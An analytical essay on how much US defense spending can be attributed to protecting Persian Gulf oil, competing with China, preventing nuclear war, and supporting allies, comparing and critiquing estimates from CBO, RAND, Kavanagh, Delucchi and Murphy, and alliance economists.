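Delucchi and Murphy wanted to know how much less the government would spend on the Gulf if American motor vehicles used no oil. In an earlier report on the same subject, *U. S. Military Expenditures to Protect the Use of Persian Gulf Oil*, they had described the task as allocating joint costs. By 2008 they thought Congress faced a different problem. They compared it to a manufacturer of many products that wants to know how its long-run costs would change if demand for one of them disappeared for good. They begin with the cost of defending every American interest in the Gulf and remove one interest at a time (in billions of 2004 dollars a year):

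| Interest removed | Basis for the amount removed | Cost left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Published estimates, adjusted, plus an assumed frequency of wars | 47–98 |
| Everything other than oil | Documents show that oil was the main concern; the percentages are assumptions | 27–73 |
| Avoiding a world recession after an oil shock | Assumption | 18–59 |
| American oil companies' investments | Trade and investment data, plus an assumption about Congress | 13–47 |
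| Oil for uses other than motor vehicles | Fuel consumption data, rounded | 6–25 |

One estimate starts with the $50 billion to $60 billion that Ravenal, Kaufmann and Steinbruner had found, but lowers the bottom of the range to $30 billion in case more of the budget was fixed than those analysts had allowed. It then assumes that the cost grew by 0.5 to 1.5 percent a year from 1991. Part of the support for this growth is a chart in which defense spending and the value of Gulf oil imports rise together between 1990 and 2004. This is weak evidence, since the attacks of September 2001 would have raised defense spending whatever the price of oil.

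To the peacetime total they add $15 billion to $25 billion a year for wars. They put the combined cost of the 1991 Gulf War and the Iraq War at about $1 trillion and suppose that such a pair of wars happens every 50 years. Both numbers are open to question. SAFE cites a later estimate by Linda Bilmes and Joseph Stiglitz, who put the full cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan at $4 trillion to $6 trillion or more. Spread over 50 years, that would be $80 billion to $120 billion a year, more than Delucchi and Murphy's whole peacetime figure. (They leave Afghanistan out because they consider it unrelated to Gulf oil.)

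The most contested step is separating oil from other American interests in the Gulf. Delucchi and Murphy assume that without oil Congress would cut peacetime spending on the Gulf by 60 to 75 percent and spending on wars there by 50 to 75 percent. The Congressional Research Service argued in 1992 that oil was only one of many American concerns in the region, and perhaps a minor one. It said the military worried more about the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. Delucchi and Murphy reply that the Service offered no evidence, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff made protecting oil a top priority in every annual posture statement from fiscal 1979 to 1989. In the statement for 1982, the Joint Chiefs ranked access to oil above both regional stability and containing the Soviets.

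The Congressional Research Service also cited Israel's security. Delucchi and Murphy answer that the United States supports Israel mainly through direct grants and would not keep large forces in the region for Israel's sake alone. RAND's history of the policy gives some reason to doubt this, because the Joint Chiefs listed both Israel's survival and access to oil as priorities in a 1978 review of strategy for the region.

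The Congressional Research Service raised two other objections, which are easier to answer. It noted that the United States did not go to war over the 1973–74 oil embargo or the Iranian disruptions of 1979. But the embargo was a trade policy, the Iranian disruptions began with a strike by oil workers, and Delucchi and Murphy claim only that the United States prepares for military threats to oil. The Service also suggested that the military was in the region to protect American citizens. Delucchi and Murphy found perhaps 10,000 American tourists in the region's oil-rich countries, out of nearly 7 million abroad, and about 50,000 American residents, most of whom probably worked in oil or related businesses.

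This evidence supports the view that oil came first, but it doesn't show what percentage of the cost to assign to oil. Doug Koplow and Aaron Martin, drawing on a study that Delucchi and Murphy also cite, assigned 67 percent to other purposes, such as regional stability and preventing one country from dominating the Gulf. On that assumption, the $47 billion to $98 billion would shrink to about $16 billion to $32 billion, less than half of what Delucchi and Murphy attribute to oil at the top of their range. The two sides mostly agree about what officials wanted but disagree about whether stability was a goal in itself or a means of protecting oil, and a document that lists both goals doesn't show which it was.

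The evidence for the remaining steps varies in quality. Delucchi and Murphy say they have no way to estimate the share for the danger of a world recession, which would hurt the United States even if it used no Gulf oil, so they assume 20 to 33 percent. For oil companies, they use data to value the companies' interests in the Gulf at $3 billion to $10 billion a year and American imports from the Gulf at $10 billion to over $40 billion, and conclude that producers' interests are worth 25 to 33 percent of consumers'. They must still assume that Congress budgets in proportion to those values. The motor vehicle share has the firmest basis, because statistics on fuel use show that about 46 percent of Gulf petroleum went to motor vehicles in 1991. They use 40 to 50 percent, rising slightly each year.

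The final estimate is $6 billion to $25 billion, or 3 to 15 cents per gallon. The top of the range was about twice the bottom at the start but is more than four times the bottom by the end, because each uncertain percentage widens the range. A 2007 commentary by Delucchi uses much the same reasoning and gives $3 billion to $30 billion. Delucchi and Murphy call their analysis "more illustrative than rigorously quantitative".

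Another problem with the calculation is that the amounts Delucchi and Murphy remove at each step, plus the amount left for motor vehicles, add up to the whole cost of defending the Gulf. Incremental costs rarely add up to the total when forces are shared. In the earlier example of three missions, they came to 60 out of 90. If the same ships guard the oil that goes into cars and the oil that heats houses, a switch to electric cars would not let the Navy withdraw ships in proportion to the oil saved. Blair told SAFE that savings are "not a gradual, linear function" and appear only after consumption falls past some point, perhaps by half. Delucchi and Murphy acknowledge that they don't know how spending varies with oil use, though they suspect that the last gallon costs more to defend than the average one.

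### Rivalry with China

Kavanagh made the first estimate of what the United States spends on military competition with China, in a paper published by Brown University's Costs of War project. She directs military analysis at Defense Priorities, a think tank that argues for a more restrained foreign policy. Her total for 2012 through 2024 is $3.4 trillion in 2024 dollars, which is about $260 billion a year and about 30 percent of all defense spending in the period. The yearly average is more than 20 times the 2027 request for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative.

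Her method is to assign China a percentage of each part of the budget:

| Component | Share assigned to China | Billions of 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 30% | 490 |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 50%, but 100% for the Marines from 2021 | 1,127 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 30% | 509 |
| Selected defense agencies | 30% | 850 |
| Military construction | 100% in Asia, 50% for defense manufacturing | 52 |
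| Intelligence | 15% | 200 |
| Nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy | 50% | 120 |
| Supplemental funding laws | 50% of submarine money in 2023, about a third of the 2024 law | 24 |
| Coast Guard | 10% at most | 1.5–16 |
| State Department military aid in Asia | 100% | 1.85 |
| Total | | about 3,390 |

Kavanagh arrives at 30 percent by reasoning that the military concentrated on Asia, Europe and the Middle East, with some effort left over for everywhere else, so Asia should get a little under a third. She then adjusts for what she knows of each service. She gives the Navy 50 percent because Asia is mostly a maritime theater and the only region where the Navy permanently stations a carrier strike group. The Marine Corps gave up its tanks and reorganized to fight in the western Pacific, so from 2021 she assigns all of its spending to China. The intelligence share is 15 percent because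 she supposes that 30 percent of the work concerns China and that half of that is military.

These shares are informed judgments, but changing them changes the total considerably. If the Navy's share were 30 percent, like the Army's and the Air Force's, the total would fall by up to $450 billion, to roughly $3 trillion. This estimate is approximate because Kavanagh's figure combines the Navy with the Marine Corps. She considers 30 percent "almost certainly too low" for the Navy and thinks it may also be low for the Air Force. Raising the Air Force and Space Force share to 50 percent would add about $340 billion.

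Leaving out military pay affects the total more than any other single choice. Kavanagh argues that the size of the force depends on many things besides strategy, and lately on how many people the services can recruit. Troop numbers fell even as the rivalry intensified. She calculates that including a third of personnel costs would add about $700 billion, or a fifth of the total. The total would be $4.4 trillion with pay included and the higher share for the Air Force, and $3 trillion with pay excluded and the lower share for the Navy.

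Kavanagh says her choices make the total an underestimate, and several do lower it. She also leaves out the separate accounts Congress created for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, although the services used those accounts to free up money in their regular budgets. But the row for defense agencies looks too high. If $850 billion is 30 percent of what those agencies spent, they spent $2.8 trillion over 13 years, or $218 billion a year. The Department of War's fiscal 2026 figure for all defense-wide spending is $208.9 billion, which includes pay and agencies that Kavanagh excludes, and the whole budget was much larger that year. Either her accounts cover more than the department's defense-wide column or her row needs correcting.

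### Why the results are so far apart

Estimates differ partly because analysts disagree about which parts of overhead depend on the mission. Kavanagh treats soldiers' pay as fixed but attributes 30 percent of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's budget to China. Delucchi and Murphy instead treat senior officials' salaries as fixed but expect the number of soldiers to shrink if a mission goes away.

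One of the two teams in RAND's work on the Gulf worked from the top down. It set aside a "core" that it did not assign to any command. This core included a third of personnel costs, a quarter of operations, research and procurement, and larger fractions of some smaller accounts. The team divided the rest among the military commands and attributed part of each command's share to energy security, including half of Central Command's. SAFE lists the result as $83 billion for 2009.

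SAFE then applied the same percentages to the 2017 base budget of $514 billion. It set aside $150 billion as the core and put the cost of energy security at $87 billion. Dividing the whole budget in the same proportions would have given $123 billion.

Forces with several missions matter even more because they account for over 90 percent of the $300 billion in GAO's 1991 report. Including or excluding them almost determines the result. Blair gave the example of an aircraft carrier, which over 50 years may deliver humanitarian aid, make a show of force, enforce a no-fly zone and fight in several wars. He called dividing its cost among those missions "fundamentally a judgment call".

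In another calculation, RAND divided the fall in each service's budget between 1991 and 2000 by the number of major units the service lost. This gave savings of $9.5 billion a year for each Army division and $14.8 billion for each carrier, in 2009 dollars. The carrier figure includes escorts, aircraft and a share of the Navy's support. RAND then applied those rates to the force that invaded Iraq in 2003 and got a total of $124 billion a year, about 20 percent of the defense budget. Five carriers accounted for $74 billion of it. RAND expected the government to save less than the total if it stopped defending Gulf oil, because it would want to keep some of those forces for other wars.

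The last source of disagreement is how to count money that the Pentagon would otherwise spend elsewhere. EPA and the highway safety agency arrived at zero partly because the Pentagon would immediately move any money it freed to other priorities. SAFE agrees that it would, but still counts the money as a cost of oil because the Pentagon could have spent it on other things, such as computer security. The agencies may be right that taxpayers would get no money back, but SAFE has the better argument about what the mission uses up.

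*U.S. Spending on its Military Commitments to the Persian Gulf* (Gholz 2016) separates three sources of cost: buying forces that the government could otherwise do without, keeping forces in the region and training them for it, and the occasional surge or war. It then considers two futures without the Gulf mission. In one, the United States still insists on being able to fight two regional wars at once, but outside the Gulf. In the other, it accepts a "1.5-war" standard and can buy fewer forces. Gholz calls the savings "relatively small" next to the defense budget. SAFE lists his estimate as $75 billion, or about 14 percent of the base budget, so analysts who agree on a figure may still disagree about whether it is large.

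The end of the Cold War is the best evidence of what happens when a major mission ends. Analysts in the 1970s and 1980s had estimated that at least half of American forces were for the defense of Europe. According to RAND, the United States then cut the forces oriented toward Europe by about 30 percent, and the defense budget fell by about 20 percent after inflation. Some units had other missions, some overhead remained, and the government kept troops in Europe to work with NATO allies and as a precaution. Ending a mission with a 50 percent share of the forces thus saved about 20 percent of the budget, or two-fifths of the share. This is only one case, and a government under more financial pressure might have cut more. At the same ratio, Kaufmann and Steinbruner's $64.5 billion for the Gulf would have meant savings of about $26 billion, far above the Pentagon's count and well below the estimates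 based on full shares.

Kavanagh's $260 billion a year likewise doesn't measure what the United States would save by ending the rivalry. She says the best measure would be the extra cost of the present strategy over a "cold peace", in which the United States would drop its commitment to defend Taiwan but keep some forces in northern Japan and farther out in the Pacific, and a naval presence near important trade routes. She has not estimated what a cold peace would cost, and warns that analysts would disagree about how many forces it needs. If the savings were again two-fifths of the mission share, they would be about $100 billion a year.

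## How much of the budget goes to preventing nuclear war?

Nuclear forces look easier to isolate than the defense of the Gulf or the rivalry with China. A submarine that carries nuclear missiles does little else, and the law requires an official estimate of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress, publishes one every two years. The latest, CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), gives a total of $946 billion for the ten years, or about $95 billion a year. Of that, $817 billion is what the Pentagon and the Department of Energy plan to spend. The other $129 billion is an allowance for cost growth, which CBO bases on how far similar programs have gone over budget in the past. The planned spending breaks down like this, in billions of dollars:

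| | 2025 | 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile submarines | 17.4 | 228 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) | 9.2 | 140 |
| Bombers | 5.7 | 65 |
| Other long-range nuclear activities | 1.9 | 21 |
| Short-range weapons | 0.8 | 15 |
| Warhead laboratories and factories | 16.7 | 193 |
| Command, communications and early warning | 14.1 | 154 |
| Total | 65.9 | 817 |

(Amounts may not add exactly because of rounding.)

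The $817 billion is 8.4 percent of planned national defense spending for the decade. CBO (2025) puts the share at 3.9 percent for 2014, when most of the programs to replace aging weapons were still being planned. The 2014 request was $23.1 billion, and CBO expects the yearly budget to peak at $91 billion in 2031, before any cost growth. The budget is rising partly because of inflation but mainly because the United States is replacing nearly all of its nuclear forces at about the same time. Dividing a single year's spending by that year's reduction in risk would therefore make deterrence look about four times as expensive in 2031 as in 2014, although the forces do much the same job.

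A ten-year average helps, but it still depends on which ten years it covers. CBO (2023) estimated $756 billion for 2023 through 2032. About a third of the increase in the estimate since then comes from moving the period two years later, which drops two cheap years and adds two expensive ones.

### What CBO counts

CBO goes through the two departments' budgets line by line and counts only the costs it can tie directly to the nuclear mission. It leaves out cleanup of old weapons sites, efforts to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, missile defense, and general overhead. CBO noted in its 2015 update that some other analysts include overhead.

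Many of the remaining items also serve conventional forces, so CBO has to choose what share of their cost to charge to the nuclear mission. CBO (2013) explains how it chose these shares in its first estimate. CBO charged 20 percent of general spending on naval reactors to the nuclear mission, because about a fifth of the Navy's nuclear-powered ships carried ballistic missiles. For two types of fighter that can drop nuclear bombs, it charged 10 percent of the cost of crews and operations but nothing for buying aircraft, because it assumed the nuclear mission required no extra planes. It charged the full cost of the communications satellites most likely to keep working in a nuclear war and none of the cost of the others.

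Each choice is reasonable, but they follow different principles. The reactor percentage comes from counting ships, while the treatment of fighters is closer to an incremental cost. CBO's total therefore combines costs apportioned in several ways, and CBO said that different judgments would have produced different totals.

### Bombers with two jobs

The most important of these percentages is for bombers. CBO counts 25 percent of the cost of the B-52 and the new B-21 as nuclear, but all of the cost of the B-2 and of nuclear cruise missiles. The 25 percent is based on how the Air Force used the B-52H in 2013. Every B-52H could carry nuclear weapons, but CBO estimated that only about a quarter of them were focused on the nuclear mission at any given time. It cited press reports that one of the Air Force's four B-52 squadrons had that mission as its focus, with planes and crews rotating through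 it. CBO assumed that the Air Force would use its next bomber in roughly the same way, and it still applied the 25 percent to the B-21 in 2025.

Counting the full cost of both bombers would raise the ten-year cost of the bomber force from $65 billion to $149 billion. Including cost growth, the total for all nuclear forces would be $1,040 billion, an increase of $9.4 billion a year.

The 25 percent describes how the Air Force uses its bombers, not how much it would save by giving up the nuclear mission. Demand for the B-21 in the Pacific is strong enough that the Air Force might buy just as many without that mission. The incremental cost would then cover little more than special equipment, training and security. But a government that wanted B-21s only for nuclear missions would still have to pay for developing the plane, so the stand-alone cost is probably well above 25 percent.

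In a different report, CBO (2017) counted the full cost of bombers because it wanted to assess decisions about the entire set of nuclear systems. This was sensible because canceling a bomber saves all of its future cost. CBO therefore has no single figure for the nuclear share of a bomber's cost. CBO also warned in 2013 against reading its totals as potential savings. Cutting the ICBM force from 450 to 225, for example, would probably have saved less than half its cost, because some infrastructure costs were fixed.

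### Wider boundaries

In 2011 a Pentagon official put nuclear spending at about $21 billion a year, while independent studies put it above $50 billion. *Resolving Ambiguity* (Rumbaugh and Cohn 2012), a report for the Stimson Center think tank, found that analysts mostly agreed about what each component cost but disagreed about which components to count.

Rumbaugh and Cohn started with "strategic forces", a program category still in use from McNamara's time, which came to $12.0 billion for 2011. The category had become unreliable because it still included the B-1 bomber, which no longer carries nuclear weapons, and left out research on the next missile submarine. They then searched public budget documents for other costs of supporting long-range nuclear forces and found another $10.8 billion. Adding $8.2 billion from the Department of Energy brought the total to $31 billion.

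Most earlier studies worked from the top down, assigning nuclear forces a percentage of the Pentagon's general support costs. That method counts overhead that CBO misses, but it assumes a missile crew needs about as much support as any other unit of similar size or cost. Adding up individual items avoids much of this guesswork, though Rumbaugh and Cohn still had trouble deciding how much of the cost of refueling planes to assign to nuclear bombers.

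Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution history of what American nuclear weapons have cost, uses a much broader definition of nuclear spending. It includes defenses against nuclear attack, the cleanup of radioactive waste, and compensation for people whom the weapons program harmed. That definition makes sense for a history of the whole program, but it is less suitable for estimating what it costs to prevent a future war. As Rumbaugh and Cohn point out, the government would still have to clean up its old sites if it disarmed tomorrow.

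The table shows how much each category adds to a yearly total, in billions of dollars. The 2014 figures are CBO's, and the recent ones come from CBO, Liang and the Department of Energy's budget request:

| | 2014 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces under CBO's rules | 23.1 | 95 (average, 2025–2034) |
| Extra cost of counting bombers in full | 3.4 (average, 2014–2023) | 9.4 (average, 2025–2034) |
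| Missile defense | 10.6 | 85.8 (2027 request) |
| Cleanup and other legacy costs | 7.0 | – |
| Threat reduction and arms control | 3.2 | 2.6 (2027 request, two largest programs) |

Including missile defense raised the total by a little under half in 2014 and would raise it by about 90 percent now, so whether to include it is by far the most important of these choices. But much of the spending on missile defense has little to do with nuclear war. The 2027 request includes $11.4 billion for interceptors of a type that American forces used heavily in this year's war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. It also includes $17.9 billion for a special fund for Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a national missile shield. AP's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports CBO's estimate for one possible version over 20 years, an average of $60 billion a year.

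### The 2027 request

CBO's next estimate is due in 2027, so the newest official figures are the administration's requests for that fiscal year. The War Department requested $71.4 billion for nuclear forces, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains warheads, requested $27.4 billion for its weapons work. The total is $98.8 billion, up from the $87 billion requested for 2026, which Liang (2025) calculated the same way in *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget*.

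The new request is already higher than the $91 billion peak that CBO projected for 2031. Part of the gap arises because the Pentagon counts all $6.1 billion for the B-21, while CBO would count about $1.5 billion. With the B-21 counted CBO's way, the request is still about $94 billion.

CBO's estimate is probably also too low for Sentinel, the new ICBM. A Pentagon review in 2024 put the program's cost at $141 billion in 2020 dollars, compared with $106 billion in the documents CBO used. CBO left out the difference because the Pentagon was restructuring the program and nobody knew when the extra costs would occur. According to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*, new cost figures were still not ready this September.

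### Why the figure may be too small

Even if CBO's total is exactly right as the cost of nuclear forces, it could be far too low as the cost of preventing nuclear war, because conventional forces also help prevent one. A nuclear war between great powers would probably grow out of a crisis or a conventional war. If American and allied forces can stop an invasion without nuclear weapons, a president has less reason to threaten to use them, and an adversary has less reason to invade.

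Nuclear and conventional forces can substitute for each other, as they did in the 1950s. President Eisenhower's strategy of "massive retaliation" relied on the threat of nuclear attack, and Rumbaugh and Cohn report that the Air Force, which was dominated by its nuclear bomber command, received an average of 44 percent of the defense budget from 1954 to 1960. Nuclear forces took a much larger share of the budget then than now, partly because the government had chosen to deter conventional attacks with nuclear threats, so the larger share isn't evidence of a greater effort to prevent nuclear war. The other services responded by describing their own programs as essential to the nuclear mission, which makes the budget labels of that period a poor guide to that effort as well.

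Some conventional forces also have a more direct role. For example, attack submarines carry no nuclear weapons but may have the job of finding an adversary's missile submarines. CBO excludes programs that secure nuclear material abroad or verify arms control treaties, even though their purpose is almost entirely to prevent nuclear war.

### Why the figure may be too large

Nuclear forces also have purposes other than preventing nuclear war. The Pentagon's 2010 review of nuclear policy, which CBO quotes, included "reassuring allies and partners" among them, along with deterring adversaries. When he defended the 2027 request in the Senate, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said that a nuclear-armed Iran would limit what the United States could do in the region, and that America's own arsenal limits its adversaries in the same way. If so, part of the money pays for freedom to use conventional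 force. A large arsenal may also bring status, though this can't be priced from the accounts.

Other spending prepares for fighting a nuclear war. The 2027 request includes $91.6 million for early design work on a nuclear weapon to destroy deeply buried targets. Supporters can argue that this weapon may also help prevent war, because an adversary who expects to lose its bunkers is less likely to attack. That differs from the justification for submarines, which are best suited to retaliating after a surprise attack because they are so hard to find.

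The case for ICBMs is more disputed. CBO says one benefit of ICBMs is that they give an attacker several hundred more targets to destroy. In *Forced Into the Right Decision?*, Fetter (2026) revisits his 2019 argument that the United States did not need to build a new ICBM. If that argument is right, much of the spending on Sentinel, the new missile, adds little or no prevention.

Some nuclear spending might make war more likely. Wilson, Preble and Ruiz (2025), in *Gambling on Armageddon*, argue that American nuclear policies are undercutting deterrence and lowering the threshold for nuclear war. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, warns that nuclear weapons are getting harder to tell from conventional ones before launch, and that a mistake in a crisis could start a nuclear war. On that view, using the same bomber for nuclear and conventional missions is dangerous, as well as making its cost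 hard to attribute.

### A low, a middle and a high figure

These objections pull in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. It is better to state a rule for each and see what it costs:

| | Billions of dollars a year | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 67 | Count only missile submarines, the warhead complex, and command, communications and early warning |
| Middle | 95 | Use CBO's rules |
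| High | 380 | Add 30 percent of the rest of the Pentagon's budget to the middle figure |

The low figure is a rough stand-alone cost for a force whose only purpose is to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. Its three parts cost $575 billion over ten years, and a proportional allowance for cost growth brings the total to about $67 billion a year. This includes the laboratories and factories at their current cost. They would probably cost less if they maintained only submarine warheads, so a more detailed estimate might be lower.

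The middle figure is the easiest to defend as the direct cost of nuclear forces, but it does not account for either objection.

The high figure counts conventional competition with a nuclear-armed rival as part of preventing nuclear war. The Pentagon's 2026 total is $944 billion after subtracting the roughly $65 billion a year in nuclear costs that CBO assigns to it. Applying Kavanagh's 30 percent for competition with China gives $283 billion, and adding CBO's $95 billion gives about $380 billion. Without the money from the July 2025 budget law, the figure would be about $330 billion. It could also be higher, since it includes nothing specifically for conventional forces that deter Russia.

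The $283 billion in the high figure pays for forces that also deter a conventional war over Taiwan, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. An analyst who charged the full amount to both dangers would count the same money twice.

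## How much is spent for allies, jobs and prestige?

Defense accounts don't record how much of a budget is meant for allies, jobs or prestige, so economists infer these motives from how budgets change. If a country cuts its forces when its allies build theirs up, it was probably buying something that the allies could supply instead. If it changes what it buys when unemployment rises, jobs were probably part of the reason for the purchases. Economists can identify a motive this way, but they can rarely tell how much money was spent on it.

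### Defense as a good that allies share

The research began with the observation that most European members of NATO spent a smaller share of their income on defense than the United States did, even though they were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves alone. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained this by treating defense as a public good for the members of an alliance, just as it is for the residents of a country. Each government therefore considers only its own benefit when it decides how much to spend, and treats its allies' contributions as free.

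Their illustration has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose (the figures here are invented) that a unit of defense costs either country 12. Big Atlantis values one more unit at 30 − Q, where Q is the number of units the two countries already have between them. Little Atlantis is half the size and values it at half as much, 15 − Q/2. Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy 18 units, because one more would then be worth exactly what it costs. Little Atlantis would buy 6 for the same reason.

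Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still wants a total of 18 units. With those already protecting it, Little Atlantis values another at only 6, less than its cost of 12, so it buys none. Big Atlantis pays for all of the defense and gets two-thirds of the benefit. The alliance also ends up with less than the 22 units that would be best for the pair. A nineteenth unit would be worth about 18 to the two countries together, but neither will buy it alone.

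In practice, small allies usually buy some defense of their own. Free protection leaves a country with more to spend, and some of that may go to defense. Olson and Zeckhauser also make an exception for wartime, when a country may put everything it can into fighting. Britain, for example, did not relax its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew.

They tested the theory on 14 NATO members, using 1964 figures. They ranked the countries by national income and by the share of that income spent on defense, and found a rank correlation of 0.49. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.) If size didn't matter, a correlation that high would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. The United States, the largest economy, spent 9.0 percent of its income on defense, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7 percent.

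Portugal doesn't fit the pattern. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent, more than any other member except the United States. Without Portugal the correlation would be 0.73. Portugal was fighting to keep its African colonies, and Olson and Zeckhauser use its forces in Angola as an example of spending that serves a purely national goal while perhaps also strengthening the alliance. They concluded from such cases that allies who distrust each other may produce larger combined forces than allies who get along, because each has its own reasons to arm.

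### The joint product model

Later economists built Portugal's situation into the theory. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) sets out the joint product model, in which each unit of military spending yields both a benefit that allies share and a private benefit that only the spender gets.

A country buys q units of military forces at a price p. Each unit produces β units of private benefit, x, and γ units of shared benefit, z:

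x = βq and z = γq

The country also enjoys the shared benefit that its allies produce, Z. It spends the rest of its income, I, on ordinary goods, c, so that c + pq = I. It then chooses q to make itself as well off as possible, given c, x and the total shared benefit z + Z. At the best choice,

p = βv + γw

where v is the amount of ordinary goods the country would give up for one more unit of private benefit, and w is the amount it would give up for one more unit of shared benefit. In words, the last unit of forces costs as much as its private and shared benefits are worth to the buyer when added together.

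If β is zero, this is the case of Big and Little Atlantis. If γ is zero, the country has no reason to care what its allies spend. When neither is zero, a larger private part means a small country can gain less by relying on a big one, because nobody else will police its colonies or employ its shipbuilders. The two benefits can also reinforce each other, in which case a country may spend more when its allies do. For example, a small army might be worth improving only if an ally provides air cover.

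Troops stationed along a border also protect the allies behind them, but they give less protection when they have a longer border to cover. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, call this thinning. A nuclear missile with enough range does not have this problem because it can deter an attack on 15 allies about as well as an attack on one.

### What the NATO data show

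This difference between missiles and troops makes the model testable. Until 1966 NATO relied mainly on the threat of an American nuclear response. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", under which it would answer an attack in proportion and escalate only if it had to. That required conventional forces, which members could also use for their own purposes, as Britain did in Northern Ireland and the Falklands. Private benefits should therefore have mattered more after 1967, and the link between a country's size and its defense burden should have weakened.

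Sandler and Murdoch report that every earlier study of 1950 through 1966 found that larger NATO members spent a significantly larger share of their income on defense. In the first years of flexible response, the correlation was significant only in 1973, and it was still insignificant in the early 1980s. Their own tests found no significant correlation in any year from 1988 through 1999. But this is weak evidence that size stopped mattering, because a sample of only about 15 countries may be too small to detect an effect.

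Sandler and Murdoch also compared what each ally paid with what it received. They measured an ally's benefit as the average of its shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders. In 1990 France paid 8.45 percent of NATO's military spending and received 6.39 percent of the benefits. The Netherlands paid 1.47 percent and received 1.54 percent. Sandler and Murdoch found no systematic difference between payments and benefits in any year of the 1990s. Earlier studies had found a mismatch in 1960 and in 1985, during President Reagan's military buildup, which put a lot of money into nuclear weapons.

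This test is easy to pass. Both sets of shares add up to 100 percent, so one ally's overpayment always offsets underpayments by others. The test also uses only the rank of each difference, so if the United States overpaid more than any other country, the size of the gap would not affect the result. The benefit measure is arbitrary too, because Sandler and Murdoch gave its three parts equal weight "in light of our ignorance" about what each ally values.

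*Budget Restraint and Military Expenditures in NATO Countries* (Rowlands 2015), a review for Canada's defense department, notes that the border measure makes Canada by far the biggest free rider in NATO because its coastline is so long. Yet for long periods Canada kept troops in Europe to defend its allies, who sent none to defend Canada. An invasion of Canada by sea was also never as serious a threat as an invasion of Europe by land. The economist Binyam Solomon argued that the coastline measure and the inclusion of Canada largely determined the earlier results. Rowlands adds that the same data often fit other theories, including those based on norms of fairness or each member's domestic politics.

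More recent research disagrees about how alliances affect military spending. Digiuseppe and Poast, in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, studied defense pacts from 1950 to 2001 and found that countries with democratic allies spend less on their own forces, presumably because they trust those allies to defend them. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* reviews studies that found positive, negative and null effects, and suggests that bargaining explains much of the variation. West Germany could have relied on the roughly 250,000 American troops it hosted, but it became one of NATO's biggest spenders, partly because American officials threatened to withdraw troops if it didn't contribute more. Japan, which faced no threat of land invasion, was much harder to pressure.

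### Why the tests don't give a dollar share

Even a perfect test of the joint product model would not show how much of a budget goes to each benefit. Suppose the last unit of forces costs 10. One government gets private benefits worth 7 and shared benefits worth 3 from it, while another gets private benefits worth 2 and shared benefits worth 8. Both buy the unit, and their budgets look the same. An economist could learn something from how each government reacts when an ally spends more, since an ally can supply the shared benefit but not the private one. But the reaction also depends on how quickly each benefit loses value as a country gets more of it, and on whether the two benefits reinforce each other. The tests on NATO data don't measure either of these separately.

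The equation implies that if a government chose its budget carefully, and nothing it bought did harm, the last dollar it spent bought at most a dollar's worth of deterrence by the government's own valuation. If that dollar also bought jobs or prestige, the deterrence was worth less than a dollar. This limit does not apply to the average dollar.

The shared benefit is also different from money spent for allies. Big Atlantis buys all 18 units for its own protection, and Little Atlantis benefits without anyone having intended it. Comparisons of national budgets can obscure this difference. The Cato Institute (2023) calculates that since about 1960 the United States has accounted for an average of 36 percent of the combined GDP of the allies, itself included, but more than 61 percent of their defense spending. If it had spent the same share of its income as the other allies did, its defense budget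 would have been roughly 64 percent smaller. But the United States used much of that money for its own reasons, including long wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and without allies it might have spent more to get the same security, so the 64 percent should not be read as a subsidy to allies.

### What does an ally cost?

A more direct approach is to measure how the US defense budget changes when the country takes on a new ally. In *Budget Breaker?*, Alley and Fuhrmann (2022) used a statistical model to compare US defense spending from 1947 to 2019 with changes in the number of alliance commitments. They estimated that one more commitment adds between $11 billion and $21 billion to the yearly budget.

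It is hard to read this as cause and effect, mainly because danger leads governments both to arm and to seek allies. The United States signed many of its major defense treaties between 1949 and 1954, when it also fought in Korea and began to prepare for a long confrontation with the Soviet Union. It would have spent more in those years with or without the treaties. A statistical model can adjust for threats only as well as researchers can measure them, and a single country's history has few separate episodes to compare. Military spending may also lead to alliances, since a country that already has a large military can promise to protect more countries.

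The estimate is also an average, so it hides differences between allies. Promising to defend South Korea, which faces a large hostile army across a land border, presumably costs more than promising to defend Luxembourg. The United States has defense treaties with about 50 countries, and multiplying the estimate by that number gives an absurd total of $550 billion to $1.05 trillion. The upper figure is more than the Pentagon's whole budget for fiscal 2026. The estimate makes more sense as the effect of adding one commitment typical of those the United States has taken on, and even then it depends on the model having accounted for threats.

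Brookings' *The Art of the Military Deal* estimates that basing American forces in wealthy allied countries costs perhaps $10 billion a year at most, which is less than Alley and Fuhrmann's low estimate for a single commitment. Both estimates can be right, because a basing cost normally leaves out the cost of having the forces at all.

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, has proposed cutting overseas security commitments by 80 percent. Egel, Grissom and colleagues (2016) report in *Estimating the Value of Overseas Security Commitments*, a RAND study, that Posen argued this would let the defense budget shrink from 3.2 to 2.5 percent of GDP. They convert the difference to $126 billion a year, or 22 percent of the budget. The budget fell by a similar share, 20 percent, after the Cold War. Twenty-two percent of the fiscal 2026 total would be about $220 billion.

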